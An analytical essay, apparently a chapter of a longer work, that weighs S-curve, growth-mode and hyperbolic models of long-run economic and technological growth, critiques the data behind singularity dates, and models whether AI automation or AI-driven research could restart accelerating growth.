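Population growth peaked in the 1960s, and some forecasters think the rest of the long acceleration is ending too. They see the record as the first half of an S-curve, which would mean there is no blow-up date. Korotayev came to a similar view from his hyperbolas, but Theodore Modis, whose list of turning points Kurzweil had used as evidence of acceleration, makes the fullest argument.

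### Modis's S-curve

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, grouped 302 events from thirteen sources into 28 turning points, from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and defined importance as

importance = added complexity × years until the next turning point

An event followed by a gap of 50 years therefore adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a gap of 100 years.

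Modis then fitted two curves, using each event's position in the list instead of its date. In the first, each event adds a fixed percentage more complexity than the one before. He calls this exponential, but in calendar years it is the same as Panov's series, in which the gaps between events shrink steadily. In the second, total complexity follows a logistic curve towards a ceiling, so the gaps shrink until the inflection point and then lengthen. He expects a ceiling because a system with too many connections becomes less able to adapt.

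The logistic curve fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30, though neither figure is low enough to rule a curve out. Its inflection point falls around 1990, and the next turning points would come in 2038, 2083 and 2152. Modis also found the other curve absurd, because it would require every future turning point to arrive before 2026. That is a good reason to expect some kind of slowdown, but not a logistic curve in particular.

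His forecast has done better than one of steady acceleration. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis 2024, first published in 2022) gives the next turning points as 2033, 2078 and 2146, the same forecast counted from 1995 instead of 2000. Steady acceleration would have brought turning points in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but Modis had seen none as important as the internet. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis 2025) then counts AI, which he dates to 2023, as the turning point expected in 2033. That makes the gap after the internet 28 years, compared with the 38 predicted by the logistic curve and about 13 by steady acceleration.

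For the 2025 paper, Modis used a new list of 14 turning points, starting with the domestication of fire. The table shows the most recent gaps between them.

| From | To | Gap in years | Compared with the gap before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, 1458 | Industrial Revolution, 1769 | 311 | 39% |
| Industrial Revolution, 1769 | Modern physics, 1896 | 127 | 41% |
| Modern physics, 1896 | Nuclear energy and DNA, 1951 | 55 | 43% |
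| Nuclear energy and DNA, 1951 | Internet, 1995 | 44 | 80% |
| Internet, 1995 | AI, 2023 | 28 | 64% |

The gaps between turning points are still shrinking, but by a smaller proportion each time than before 1951. If each gap had continued to be about 41 percent as long as the one before, infinitely many turning points would have arrived by 1990. This slowdown is the best evidence in Modis's data for an S-curve. A tendency to remember recent events in more detail can't easily explain it, since that would make the latest gaps too short.

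The evidence still consists of only two gaps, and they depend on which turning points Modis counts. He puts social media in the same turning point as AI, although he recalls someone telling him that Facebook mattered as much as the internet. Counting social media separately, at about 2008, would split the last gap into gaps of 13 and 15 years, and the 13-year gap would match the prediction from steady acceleration.

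### Recognizing an inflection point

A logistic curve and a hyperbola can look almost the same until shortly before the inflection point. In Modis's version, the logistic curve makes each gap longer than steady acceleration would by a factor of

(1 + e^(α(n − m)))²

Here n is the turning point's position in the list, m is the position of the inflection point, and α sets how fast the gaps shrink at first. Long before the inflection point, the exponential term is tiny and the factor is almost 1. The next table uses Modis's 2025 estimate of 0.79 for α.

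| Turning points left before the inflection point | Gap on the logistic curve, compared with steady acceleration |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4% longer |
| 4 | 9% longer |
| 3 | 20% longer |
| 2 | 45% longer |
| 1 | 2.1 times as long |
| 0 | 4 times as long |

Errors in dating hide the early differences between the curves. Modis gives two dates, 800 years apart, for the turning point that includes writing and the wheel, and the choice between them changes the gap to the next turning point by a third. Therefore, only the last two or three turning points can distinguish the curves. He acknowledges that everything before the Renaissance has little effect on his fit. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that his original data could be either the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

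The clearest sign of an S-curve would be a gap between turning points much longer than the one before. Modis expects the next turning point in 2050 to 2052, which would make the gap after AI about as long as the gap between the internet and AI. He expects the following one between 2085 and 2092, so his theory predicts no clear lengthening until late this century. An early turning point would count against the theory sooner. It would come in about 2041 if the next gap shrank in the same proportion as the last.

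The percentage growth rate can be measured every year and can show a slowdown before the inflection point. On a hyperbola, this rate keeps rising until the blow-up date, but on a logistic curve it falls from the start. By the inflection point it has halved, although the absolute yearly increase is then at its largest. World population growth also slowed in percentage terms while remaining large in absolute terms. Its rate fell after the 1960s, but the population grew by more people in the 1980s than in any earlier decade.

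*Predicting system dynamics*, from the New England Complex Systems Institute, suggests that a process has probably passed its inflection point once new data stop changing the fitted curve's estimated values. Modis's curve fails this test, because his 2002 fit put the inflection point around 1990 and the position he gives in 2025 corresponds to about 2016. The estimate moved forward 26 years in the 23 years between the two papers, so it has stayed close to the present.

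### Huebner's count of innovations

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, looked for a slowdown in a much longer list. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. His fitted curve peaked in 1873 and fell throughout the twentieth century. Patents per person in the United States peaked in 1916. He estimated from the area under his curve that humanity had already developed 85 percent of all economically worthwhile technology, and would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038.

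Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, collected several criticisms of Huebner's work. Kurzweil called his list of innovations arbitrary. Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas behind nanotechnology, preferred to track specific abilities, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computing, and noted that only some of these had grown exponentially. John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change, argued that much modern progress happens inside computers, where people don't notice it. Huebner replied that an innovation too obscure for historians of technology to notice is probably minor.

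The patent figures turned out to be the weaker half of his case. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports Smart's finding that, in newer data, American patents per person had recovered to 95 percent of their peak, which is inconsistent with a bell curve.

Dividing by population also exaggerates the worldwide decline. The twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but population grew nearly fourfold, so the book would have had to list almost four times as many events a year in 2000 as in 1900 to keep the per-person rate level. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that innovators had become a smaller share of humanity.

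In 2024, Huebner's curve falls below the highest innovation rate of the Dark Ages, which is hard to reconcile with recent progress in AI. But he had written that the limit might lie in the human brain rather than in technology, and he named AI among the inventions that might raise the rate again.

### The rising cost of progress

According to Naked Capitalism's *The Prospects for Technology-Driven Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon found that computers and digital communications had produced little growth compared with the great inventions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Public sanitation, electricity and combustion engines had raised American productivity quickly. He regarded the faster growth of 1996 to 2004 as temporary.

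Later figures are consistent with this view. RMIT's *Are we living through an era of extraordinary technological progress* reports that US productivity grew by 1.4 percent a year from 2005 to 2025, down from 2.1 percent in an earlier period. At the slower rate, productivity doubles in about 50 years instead of 33. Even steady growth at 2.1 percent would have been evidence against a hyperbola, because hyperbolic growth requires the rate itself to rise.

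Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, offer an explanation. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each one achieves:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Their best-known example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, which is steady growth of 35 percent a year. To count researchers, they divided the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014 the industry needed 18 times as many researchers for the same growth, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18. Narrower and broader definitions of chip research give factors of 8 and 26.

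Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, which implies a 41-fold fall in research productivity. Researchers also found falling research productivity in farming, medicine and most of the companies they examined. One possible reason is that researchers have more to learn before they can add anything new. NBER's *Great Inventions Come Later in Life* reports that the average age at which people make great discoveries rose by five or six years over a century.

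These figures depend on counting an idea as a fixed percentage improvement. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title. By their measure, a team that adds the same number of transistors every year is becoming less productive.

Progress also gets harder much faster in some fields than in others. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, growing about three-million-fold, and each doubling needed only about 14 percent more researchers than the last. Corn yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research on corn seeds grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009.

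### When population shrinks

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had proposed a model in 1995 that shows how harder ideas and a shrinking population could bend a hyperbola into an S-curve. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, write it as

yearly increase in A = δ · H · A^(1−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, H is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δH/A^β. If β is zero, as in Kremer's simple model, a fixed number of researchers keeps knowledge growing at a constant rate. If β is above zero, the number of researchers must keep rising to hold that rate steady.

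Even if ideas became harder to find, the people-and-ideas loop would not have stopped while population still responded to technology. In Kremer's example, doubling technology supports eight times as many people. If β is 1, that doubling makes further growth only twice as hard to achieve, so eight times as many researchers would still speed up growth.

Once population stops growing, the loop no longer supplies extra researchers. If their number stays constant, knowledge keeps growing but at an ever lower percentage rate. If it shrinks, knowledge approaches a ceiling. Suppose β is 1, knowledge now grows by 1 percent a year, and the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year. All future research then adds up to 100 years of work at today's level, so the ceiling is twice today's stock of knowledge.

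The population argument for an S-curve is stronger than Modis's because it explains both halves of the curve. Rising population made growth accelerate, and smaller families would slow it. The slowdown could still come late, since countries can train a larger share of their people as researchers, and it might not come at all if AI does the research.

### Recent evidence on research

Fort and colleagues dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They followed American companies from 1977 to 2021 and measured patenting separately from economic growth. Patents per dollar of research spending rose, and an increase in a company's patents was followed by about as much growth as in earlier years. The part of growth that patents don't explain weakened. These results suggest that companies still find ideas but something else is slowing growth, perhaps that firms now benefit less from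 one another's discoveries. Patents cover only some ideas, so the most important ones could still be getting scarcer.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that the return on an extra dollar of research had roughly doubled. They also asked why companies keep spending more on research if its productivity is supposedly collapsing. They answer that research works well, but competitors make its results obsolete sooner. A company can profit from an invention that mainly takes sales from a rival, but such an invention adds much less to the economy as a whole.

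Neither study shows that growth is accelerating. In Fort and colleagues' data, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. According to an essay for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, the two sides largely agree that steady percentage progress has needed more and more research. They disagree about the cause, which matters for forecasts. The slowdown may be permanent if good ideas are running out, but if it has other causes, better competition policy or faster sharing of knowledge could reverse it.

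### Is the slowdown only local?

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and Morris's index shows that one region can slow while another advances. Between 1 CE and 1200, the Western score fell by 28 percent while the Eastern score rose by 25 percent. Slower growth in today's richest countries might similarly be a local event in a longer acceleration.

The same scores also show that the leading edge of development can stand still for over a thousand years, since the leading score in 1200 was still slightly below its level in 1 CE. The current slowdown also looks more widespread than those earlier ones. Family size is falling across most of the world, and *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes growth as slower globally, with American productivity rising faster than in many similar economies.

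Morris doubts that humanity could level off at the top of an S-curve, because he expects a halt in growth to end in collapse. Modis expects a long, gentle decline in the pace of change. Morris's warning applies better to farming societies that pressed against the limits of their land than to countries whose populations shrink because people choose smaller families. A smaller population needs less food and energy, although it may struggle to support the old and pay for research.

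In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Morris used the story of a turkey that eats well every morning for most of a year, decides that it is safe, and is killed on Thanksgiving. He concluded that forecasters need to understand what drives a trend and what could break it. By that standard, Jones's model is more useful than Modis's curve. In Jones's model, a shortage of human researchers causes the slowdown, so the model also shows what would have to change for growth to accelerate again.

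## Whether the historical record can fix a date

Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve to 12,000 years of economic output. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson reads a similar record as a few long growth modes with jumps between them. Within each mode, the economy doubles at a roughly constant pace. If Hanson is right, the record gives reason to think another jump may come, but only a very loose idea of when.

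### Three growth modes and a possible fourth

Hanson started with estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad DeLong and replaced the oldest population figures behind them. This gave him 54 data points, going back to 2 million BCE. The table shows his preferred version of the model. The first row covers the largest animal brains, which he uses as a reference for growth before there was an economy.

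| Growth mode | Became dominant | Doubling time | Number of doublings | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BCE | 34 million years | About 16 | |
| Hunting | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 8.9 | 150 times |
| Farming | 4856 BCE | 909 years | 7.6 | 250 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 by 2000 | 140 times |

Hanson's date for industry looks far too late because he counts a mode as dominant only when it contributes more than the older economy. Farming and hunting competed for land and labour, so farming took over quickly. Industry and farming complemented each other, which made the shift to industry much more gradual. Around 2000 the whole economy was still doubling only about every 15 years.

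Hanson's model misses the data by 1.7 percent on average. The best hyperbola misses by 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison is a little unfair to the hyperbola, because Hanson's model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola needs only two or three.

Hanson estimates the speed of a fourth mode by assuming that the next jump will resemble an earlier one. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each past increase in speed gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a simpler version of his model, industry's doubling time is 15 years, and the fourth mode's is between about 18 days and four years.

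To date the next jump, he assumes that industry will last for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode did. Output has already doubled more times under industry than under hunting or farming, so those two comparisons put the jump in 1976 and 1996. The comparison with animal brains puts it in 2072. Another way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 and 2120, and the simpler model gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162, so the ten dates span about two centuries.

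Hanson also checked what his method would have predicted in 1900. His preferred model would have got industry's doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but would have put its arrival in 2060 instead of 2020. He concludes that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), Hanson expected a jump within about fifty years, but in a later abstract he claims only that the record "weakly suggests" one within a century.

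A hyperbola gives more warning, because growth speeds up all the way to the blow-up date. In Hanson's account the economy may need to reach some minimum size or level of technology before a faster mode becomes possible, and steady growth beforehand gives no sign of how close that point is. The change itself would be sudden. In one example he supposes that it becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. (That 2047 has no connection with Roodman's date.)

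The two accounts become more similar after the first jump. Nine doublings of two weeks each would take about four months, and a fifth growth mode 150 times faster would complete another nine in less than a day. Roodman points out that a series of such jumps would also end in a singularity. Hanson doubts there would be many jumps, because he expects the economy to reach physical limits within a few decades of the first one.

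Growth since 2000 has also been slower than Hanson's preferred model implies. A new calculation from the model gives output growth of about 4.7 percent a year around 2010, even after removing an allowance that DeLong made for better products. Actual growth between 2000 and 2019 was about 3.7 percent a year.

Other economists also find steps, but of a different kind. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity rises by the same absolute amount each year, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find further evidence favouring this pattern over exponential growth. Between steps, percentage growth would slowly decline, so a forecaster using only the latest period would predict a continued decline rather than a singularity.

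### Garfinkel's argument

An explosion is easier to predict if growth was accelerating long before the Industrial Revolution. In that case the revolution was one stage of an old trend, and the slower growth of recent decades may be a pause. If growth was roughly steady for thousands of years and then jumped, there is no long trend to extend. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence for an old trend.

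He begins with the quality of the data. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades before Kremer's article.

Garfinkel then takes the figures at face value and finds that they still don't show a clear acceleration. He uses the same kind of formula as Kremer and Roodman:

growth rate of population = a · P^b

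Here P is population, a is a constant and b corresponds to Roodman's B, so growth is exponential when b is 0 and hyperbolic when b is above 0. Using data up to 1700, Garfinkel gets a range of about −0.2 to 0.5 for b, which includes 0 and so allows for exponential growth. The estimate does not rise clearly above 0 until about 1750.

When longer periods get more weight, b is instead above zero for most of history. But this difference comes mainly from a single data point, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, when people were first taking up farming. Without it, b is again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

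His next point explains why Kremer's fit looked so good. Suppose population didn't grow at all before 1700 and grew by a steady 2 percent a year afterwards. The formula would still give a value of b above zero, because growth was faster when population was larger. So a good fit to the whole period can't show whether growth accelerated over a long time or jumped once.

Finally, Garfinkel argues that a single jump fits other evidence at least as well. Archaeologists can estimate past populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. In many regions these counts rise sharply around the start of intensive farming and then level off or fall. The Industrial Revolution was also very local. Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. If population size were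 the main cause of technical progress, we would expect the reverse. Pre-industrial societies also got nearly all their energy from plants, which may have held growth down until people learned to use coal.

Garfinkel concludes that history gives less reason to expect a growth explosion than many people think, but he does not claim that none will come. He accepts that growth may have jumped twice already, with farming and with industry, and he thinks a forecaster who knew only that could reasonably put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent.

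### Where the ancient figures come from

Most of the long series depend on the same book, the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces the connections. Kremer used the atlas for most of his figures, with United Nations data after 1920 and older estimates by Edward Deevey for dates before 10,000 BCE. Angus Maddison, who produced the standard figures for historical output, used the atlas to fill gaps and relied on it heavily for dates before 1500. When several of these series agree, the reason may only be that they share this source.

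McEvedy and Jones were frank about how little they knew. For Poland before the fourteenth century, they had only general ideas about the likely population density. They often gave similar countries identical growth rates, and many of those rates are suspiciously round. They also defended their world total for the year 1 by saying it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone expected. Because they picked that total partly to suit an exponential curve, it can't provide a fair test of whether growth was exponential.

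Whether population growth appears to have accelerated before 1500 depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. The atlas gives about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. With these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,140 years in the second, which looks like acceleration. If the true population in the year 1 was 255 million, one and a half times the atlas's figure, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,040 years, which means growth slowed down.

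An error of that size is quite possible. HYDE, a database used in climate research, gives error ranges for population of 5 percent in 1900, 25 percent in 1700, 75 percent in the year 1 and 100 percent in 10,000 BCE. It combines the atlas with other population estimates and interpolates between their dates. Roodman decided not to use HYDE's population figures because interpolated points look like extra evidence but contain no new information.

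Ancient output is even less certain than ancient population, because calculating it also requires an estimate of income per person. Roodman assumes $400 a year in 10,000 BCE, which is Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Maddison supplies average incomes for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

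DeLong instead measured how income and population growth were related between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, and applied that relationship as far back as 1 million BCE. His method gives a rise in income per person of more than a fifth between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison's estimates give a slight fall.

### How much the doubtful figures affect the date

Roodman repeated his calculation with several versions of the data.

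| Data | Median blow-up year |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE (his preferred version) | 2047 |
| The same, with uncertain figures lowered by up to 63 percent | 2050 |
| The same, with uncertain figures raised to as much as 2.7 times their value | 2043 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, with one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, with a figure for every year after 1950 | 2060 |
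| World population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

Very large changes to the ancient figures move the predicted date by only three or four years, while a different selection of figures from after 1950 moves it by nineteen. The ancient record therefore has little influence on the date, but it matters more for whether an accelerating curve is the right model. Roodman's test doesn't settle that question because he moved all the old figures in the same direction, whereas an error in the figure for year 1 alone could remove the acceleration between ancient and medieval times.

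The simulations in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* also show how little an ancient observer could have known about the date. When the model starts in 10,000 BCE, the median blow-up comes in 1527. In a sample of twenty simulated histories, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others haven't exploded by 5000 CE. The range narrows to 2047 plus or minus 16 years only when the model starts from the economy of 2019.

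### Replies to Garfinkel

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to show acceleration. He still prefers continuous acceleration because it is a simpler explanation than three separate exponential growth modes. He also points out that growth clearly sped up after 1500, the period with the best data, and that the three-mode model fits that period badly. Garfinkel answers that a change from a farming economy to an industrial one could easily take several centuries, so acceleration during those centuries fits his account too. The arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes also raised population in Europe and China at that time, a gain that could not be repeated.

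Christiano and Garfinkel also disagree about China. Christiano suspects that it would have industrialized within a few centuries of Europe, a short delay on the scale of 10,000 years. Garfinkel replies that most economic historians see no sign of this. China's population grew quickly, but largely because farmers planted new crops on poor land. One set of estimates shows income per person falling by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840.

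In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman objects that much of Garfinkel's essay tests whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which means a b of 1. A singularity requires only that b be above 0, and Roodman's own estimate for output is 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that whether b is above 0 was the more important test. His range for b before 1700 is −0.2 to 0.5, which fits both steady growth and an acceleration nearly as strong as Roodman's, so the early data are too weak to support either side.

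Roodman's model, however, underpredicts growth during the Industrial Revolution. When he fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the following years, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated this for later dates, each time using all the data before them, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the chance of three such results in a row anywhere among the fourteen dates he tested would be about one in 90. Since 1990, by contrast, output has been lower than the model predicted. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, and he now finds it plausible that growth accelerates in bursts.

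This is a large concession to Garfinkel, because the best statistical case for one long curve works badly for the event that any theory of growth most needs to explain. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, goes further and agrees with the statistician Cosma Shalizi that the singularity already happened in the long nineteenth century.

Holden Karnofsky uses the idea of accelerating growth in his essays on the future of AI, and in *A note on historical economic growth* he calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit for it. That seems fair for the period since farming began. The best evidence for an older trend may be Kremer's comparison of isolated regions, because it relies on how advanced each region was in about 1500 rather than on ancient growth rates. But it can show only that larger populations tend to invent more, not when growth will next speed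 up.

### Do the dates recede?

The table lists the main forecasts in the order in which their authors made them.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Date | Method | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | Adams | 1921 | Each phase of history lasts the square root of the one before | Passed; thought did not reach a limit |
| 1960 | Von Foerster and colleagues | 2026 | Hyperbola for population | Passed; about 8.3 billion people |
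| 1965 | Good | By 2000 | Judgement about computers | Passed; no ultraintelligent machine |
| 1993 | Vinge | 2005 to 2030 | Mainly the trend in computer hardware | Open |
| 1998 | Hanson | By about 2048 | Jumps between growth modes | Open; no jump so far |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | 2029, human-level AI | Trends in hardware and brain research | Open; looks close to right |
| 2001 | Johansen and Sornette | 2052 | Hyperbola with waves for population and share prices | Open; population growth is still slowing |
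| 2003 | Panov | 2004 | Shrinking gaps between turning points | Passed; no blow-up |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 2045, singularity | Price of computing | Open; computing is improving more slowly than he assumed |
| 2010 | Morris | 2103 | Twentieth-century growth in social development | Open |
| 2018 | Korotayev | 2027 or 2029 | Hyperbola for turning points | Open; no agreed way to score it |
| 2020 | Roodman | 2047 | Hyperbola with random shocks for world output | Open; growth is far below the curve |

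All four dates that have passed were wrong. But four is a small sample, and the forecasts concern different events, so these failures are weak evidence about the remaining dates. A better test is how a date changes when forecasters add new data.

Singularity dates estimated from population data have quickly moved later. Von Foerster and colleagues used data up to 1958 and got 2026. Johansen and Sornette's simplest formula, with data up to 1998, gave 2078, and Roodman's population model, with data up to 2019, gives 2175. The three methods differ, but the gap between the end of the data and the predicted singularity grew from 68 years in the first estimate to 156 years in the last.

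Roodman provides a cleaner comparison for output because he used the same model twice. With data up to 2000 the median date is 2031, and extending the data to 2019 moves it to 2047.

The estimated date of the singularity changes because it depends on the current growth rate. If the growth rate stays constant, so does the estimated time remaining, and the date moves one year later every year. If growth slows, the date moves by more than a year each year. It stays fixed only if growth keeps accelerating, and world economic growth has not done so in recent decades.

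Predicted dates for AI used to move back as well, though for a different reason. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Both experts and non-experts most often put it 15 to 25 years in the future, and the experts' predictions looked no different from earlier ones that had already failed. Most of these people relied on their own judgement rather than a formula, and they seem to have shared a sense of how far away such a machine ought to be.

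That pattern no longer holds. The 2022 Metaculus forecast put human-level AI about three decades earlier than the 2018 survey of experts did, although different definitions account for some of the gap. Kurzweil's date was thirty years away when he first gave it and is now about three years away. Forecasters have brought their dates forward because AI models improved quickly, not because they learned anything new about ancient economies.

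## Whether AI can take the place of population growth

Recent progress in AI could still be connected to the long acceleration of history if AI can do what a growing population used to do. The best-known version of this idea is *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), by the blogger Scott Alexander. He calls the essay very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano.

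Alexander notes that the time the world economy took to double shrank for thousands of years, then stopped shrinking around 1960. He thinks this happened because richer families had fewer children, which broke the loop in which more people produced more ideas and more ideas supported more people. Industrial machines did the work of many laborers but couldn't invent anything. AI that does research could restart the loop, because money would buy more AI, which would produce more ideas and more money. Hyperbolic growth could then resume even if each AI were not much smarter than a person.

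AI is also not subject to a limit that would eventually have broken the old loop, which is that population can't grow faster than people can raise children. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, at a rate that would double the population in about 35 years. The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months, according to figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

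Alexander's historical claim is weaker than his mechanism. He says an ancient Egyptian or Roman economist with modern methods would have predicted a singularity in the early twenty-first century. But his graph counts years back from 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which already assumes that date. Roodman's simulations from 10,000 BCE gave a median date of 1527, and Yakovenko's population trend before 1700 pointed to 3130. The argument about AI doesn't depend on this claim, because it requires only that more researchers produce faster progress.

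### When machines do all the work

Economists can state the condition for a restored loop exactly. With human researchers, a slightly more general form of Jones's model is

growth rate of A = c · H^λ / A^β

As before, A is technology, H is the number of researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. c is a constant, and λ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of H. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, take a value of about 0.32 for λ/β from Bloom and colleagues' work on the US economy. At that value, if the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by about 1.3 percent a year.

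Now suppose that machines can do every job, including research. Output becomes

Y = A · K^γ

K is the stock of everything money can buy, which now includes computers running AI workers, and γ measures how much output rises when K grows and technology stays the same. Money also buys research, so research spending, I, replaces the number of human researchers:

growth rate of A = c · I^λ / A^β

If K and research spending both double, technology eventually rises by a factor of 2^(λ/β) and output by a factor of 2^(λ/β + γ). Growth is hyperbolic when

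λ/β + γ > 1

because doubling the inputs then more than doubles output, and the extra output pays for the next doubling sooner. With λ/β at 0.32, γ must be above 0.68. A second copy of every factory, computer and AI worker ought to produce as much as the first, which would make γ equal to 1. When people are still needed, γ is only about 0.3, since extra machines are of limited use without extra workers.

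The table gives new calculations for three values of γ. They assume that the first doubling of K takes 20 years and that technology catches up fully after each doubling. The second assumption makes the acceleration slightly too fast.

| γ | λ/β + γ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (people still needed) | 0.62 | 26 years | 214 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 18 years | 9 years | About 250 years |
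| 1 | 1.32 | 16 years | 3 years | About 100 years |

An economy can therefore cross the threshold and still be a century or more from a singularity. The date depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. If it took two years instead of 20, output in the last two rows would reach infinity in about 25 and 10 years, respectively.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the price of an AI worker to estimate how fast output could grow. They assume that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and the hardware for that cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. On those figures, even without technological progress, output would grow by more than 30 percent a year if the economy invested at least 20 percent of its income, a normal rate in Western history. They define growth of 30 percent a year as "explosive growth". At that rate output doubles about every two years and eight months, but the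 growth is exponential and so has no blow-up date.

This result is sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing speed. At 10¹⁴ calculations per second, Kurzweil's 2024 estimate, the formula requires the economy to invest only 4 percent of its income. At his earlier estimate of 10¹⁶, it would have to invest all of it. The calculation also assumes that AI software runs as efficiently as the brain. An AI that needs a hundred times more computing than a person would delay the explosion considerably, even with falling hardware prices.

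Other economists find the same possibility in different models. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) shows that growth can explode once machines take over enough of production, because the economy can then expand by building more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu also summarize a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, who argued that AI able to replace workers would bring back the increasing returns behind growth's past acceleration. Davidson estimated a 30 percent chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

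### A smaller loop inside AI research

A feedback loop could start long before machines can do every job, because AI that can improve AI may be enough. Researchers measure part of this progress as algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing a program needs to reach a given ability. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes efficiency gains as "population growth for AI labor", which is almost exactly the replacement Alexander had in mind.

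If AI did all the research, AI progress would speed up if each doubling of research effort more than doubled efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort in three areas of AI research. At those values, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it.

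People still do much of the research, so the loop is weaker now. Cunningham and colleagues break it into three links and multiply them:

- how much efficiency improves when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency improves

The estimate for the first link is about 1, which means that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. For the third link, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. The loop then sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which works out to about 15 percent more research for every point.

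Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent per point, so a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only about half. That extra effort eventually raises efficiency by half, the next gain is smaller, and the process fades unless companies keep adding people and chips. At 20 percent per point, each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort about two and a half times, and progress would accelerate on its own.

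The estimate of 9 percent is shaky because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Cunningham and colleagues also see signs that the figure is rising. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026 but might become so soon. In their model, a machine that can design better machines does not guarantee Good's intelligence explosion, because progress will still slow down if each improvement is hard enough to find.

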